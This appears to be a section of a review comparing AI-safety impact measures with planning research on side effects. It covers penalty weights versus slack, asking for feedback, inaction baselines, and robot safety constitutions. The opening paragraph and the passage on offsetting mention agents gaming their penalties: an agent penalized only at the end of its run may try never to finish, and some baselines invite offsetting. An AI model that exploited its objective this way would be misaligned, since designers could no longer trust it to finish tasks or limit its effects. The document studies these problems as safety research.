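Formal treatment also showed that an agent penalized for harm to others only when its run ends may try never to finish, a problem that informal discussion could easily miss. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues proved that this cannot happen when every step is penalized, there is no discounting and the agent has some way to finish.

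The first Toronto papers came two years after Turner's series. That is not long for work of this kind, and nothing suggests that the divide between the two fields delayed them.

### Slack in place of a penalty weight

Existential-risk researchers could have used slack, an idea from planning research, to avoid tuning the weight of an impact penalty. In 2019, Krakovna and colleagues had to try eight weights from 0.1 to 300. The paper on slack did not exist yet, but it was public by the time they published their next experiments in late 2020.

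Technically, this would have worked in a gridworld. Let x(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s, the quantity that Zhang's linear program already uses. Let d(s, a) be the impact penalty for that action. The designer then solves

minimize Σ x(s, a) · d(s, a), subject to Σ x(s, a) · r(s, a) ≥ V₁,best − δ

along with the usual constraints that make x consistent with the environment. Here r is the task reward, V₁,best is the best achievable total and δ is the slack. The stepwise inaction baseline fits this form directly, because it compares an action with doing nothing in the same state. The baseline in which the agent never acts would also require the state to include the time.

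In the Sushi and Vase gridworlds, safe and unsafe behaviour earn the same task reward, so a slack of zero should be enough. In Box, the slack would be the reward lost to the extra steps on the safer path. A designer can estimate that number more easily than a weight, which has to convert lost reachability into reward. Saisubramanian and colleagues described this difficulty in their overview, noting that the task and its side effects may have different units.

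But slack would not have made the agents any safer than a well-chosen weight. Any policy that is best for some weight is also best for some slack, namely the amount of task reward it gives up. If another policy gave up no more reward and had a lower penalty, it would have scored better under that weight. Slack also doesn't fix a bad baseline. With the starting state as baseline, an agent with zero slack would still take the sushi off the belt.

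The linear program can also produce odd solutions that rely on random choices. In the tool example, discarding the tool has a cost of 2 and the high shelf has a cost of 3. With a slack of 0.5, the solution is to discard the tool half the time, which makes the average cost exactly 2.5. To prevent this, a designer would have to rule out random choices or pick a larger slack.

Nobody can solve such a program exactly in SafeLife, which has billions of states, and an approximate method would first have to estimate the best possible reward. Machine-learning researchers had their own methods for learning under constraints, including one that Turner's group already cited, so the group did not need planning research to try this. The missed improvement was modest and would mostly have saved designers some tuning.

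### Questions alongside penalties

Lindner and colleagues proposed that an agent ask for feedback when its impact penalty is high, but none of the main papers tested this combination.

In the tool example, relative reachability with a weight of 10 makes the robot use the high shelf, at a cost of 3. If the owner would be glad to get rid of the tool, asking one question lets the robot discard it at a cost of 2, which saves 1. If the owner says yes one time in ten, asking saves 0.1 on average, so it is worth asking only if the question bothers the owner by less than 0.1.

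A robot that asks only when the penalty is high would never ask about the high shelf, where the person can't reach the tool, because the penalty there is 0. Such questions can correct false alarms, but they don't reveal harms that the penalty misses. Zhang's robot would avoid the high shelf until someone allowed it, if its model had a feature for whether the person can reach the tool. It would therefore be better to combine the two methods, with a short list of features that always require permission and the penalty for everything else.

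An agent's questions must also be ones that a person can understand. A question about relative reachability can mention the tool and the bin, because a person can understand the states in a small gridworld. In SafeLife, the auxiliary reward was a number computed by a neural network. Nobody could say whether the agent may raise it by 0.3, though someone might be able to judge a picture of the predicted result. Saisubramanian and colleagues called finding understandable representations for such questions "largely an open problem", so existential-risk researchers could not have taken a ready solution from planning research.

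### Baselines for a changing world

The best-documented missed improvement is one that Zhang's second paper could have taken from Turner's 2019 paper, which it cites. Both of Zhang's papers require a locked feature to keep its starting value. The second assumes that nothing changes unless the robot changes it and leaves other cases to future work, although Turner's paper had already introduced the stepwise inaction baseline for worlds that change by themselves.

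If a person opens a door that Zhang's robot must leave closed, the robot no longer has a safe plan. Two changes to the linear program would help:

- Stepwise inaction: forbid an action only if it leaves a locked feature different from how doing nothing at that step would leave it. The program needs no additional states.
- Inaction from the start: simulate a run in which the robot does nothing, and require locked features to match that run at every step. The state now has to include the time, so a building with 288 states and a limit of 20 steps has 5,760.

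Both let the person open the door. They differ when effects are delayed, as in Krakovna's example of a robot that has to go out while the wind threatens a vase. If the stepwise rule covers only the next step, it doesn't count the broken vase. If it covers later steps too, it forbids the robot to open the door at all, because the vase would break if the robot then did nothing. With a penalty instead of a ban, the robot could at least incur the penalty once and leave. Comparison with a run in which the robot never acts gives the right answer, which is that the robot may open the door if it closes it before the wind breaks the vase.

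That baseline can cause offsetting in penalty-based agents. Zhang's method partly avoids this because features that the task requires the robot to change are free. Randomness is harder to handle because the program would have to track both the actual state and the state that would have resulted from inaction, up to 82,944 pairs in the same building.

So borrowing would have worked in small, predictable worlds. It would have improved the method's design but not the results in Zhang's papers, because the carpets in them change only when the robot walks on them.

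The analysis of baselines would have added less to the Toronto papers. In classical planning nothing changes unless the agent acts, so the starting state and the result of doing nothing are the same. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues let other agents act only after the first has finished. They knew of Krakovna's baselines but left most of them to future work. The analysis would matter once several agents act at the same time, a case Klassen and colleagues said their method does not cover.

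### Why the losses were probably small

The main papers' experiments were too simple to show much benefit from most of these improvements. They ran in simulation, many of them on grids of at most 15 × 15 squares. *AI Safety Gridworlds* describes such tests as minimal checks, because an algorithm that fails them is unlikely to be safe in harder environments, but passing them proves much less.

Both groups' exact methods also become too slow as the world grows, which was their most serious difficulty. When Klassen and colleagues added two irrelevant copies of every object except the agents to a storage problem, the time needed to translate it for the planner rose from 0.9 seconds to about 50. Zhang and colleagues needed about 41 seconds to find the best question when there were 14 carpets. For a 10 × 10 grid with 40 carpets, they gave up on exact answers and stopped part of the search after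 five seconds. Relative reachability has the same problem because it compares every pair of states. Neither group had a general solution that the other could have borrowed.

The exception is AUP in SafeLife, which replaced exact calculation with neural networks. The Toronto reward needs only an estimate of how well other agents could do from the final state, and a network could supply that too. Alizadeh Alamdari's group used a tabular method instead, a year after the SafeLife paper. But the group would still have needed to know what the other agents want, and it acknowledged that it had not addressed how to estimate this realistically. Turner's method avoids the question by using random auxiliary rewards.

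Small experiments don't prove that the separation between the two fields was harmless, because more contact might have led someone to a method that neither group thought of. Comparing existing papers can't rule that out.

### Robot constitutions and multi-agent planning

Some recent robot planners are language models, so their safety rules can be written in ordinary English. *Refusals That Bend* (2026) studies planners built on vision-language models, which take images and text. Each query begins with a description of the robot, including its single arm and maximum load of 100 kg, followed by a "safety constitution" of 63 rules. One rule is to avoid actions that could cause people harm or discomfort. The hand-written constitutions in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) include Asimov's three laws and a version that adds a law protecting humanity as a whole.

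These constitutions are closer to Weld and Etzioni's constraints than to an impact measure, because they express the designer's wishes as rules and don't measure how much the robot has changed its surroundings. Weld and Etzioni had to translate Asimov's first law into logic because a planner in 1994 could not interpret the word "harm". A language model can, which saves the designer from listing facts, but the rules alone don't give the kind of guarantee that comes from checking every action against a constraint. Asimov's laws also don't cover the original side-effect problem, in which a robot breaks a vase, because nobody is injured.

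In multi-agent planning, researchers still use methods from the planning strand. Rustagi's 2025 work, for example, keeps the ordered objectives of the slack method.

Two papers on robot constitutions are too few to show that researchers have stopped using impact measures for language-model agents. For software agents, the 1994 method may be the easiest to revive. A program between the agent and the disk could refuse to delete any file that has no backup. It would only have to check whether a backup exists, whereas relative reachability would need a model of everything the agent could still do after the deletion.
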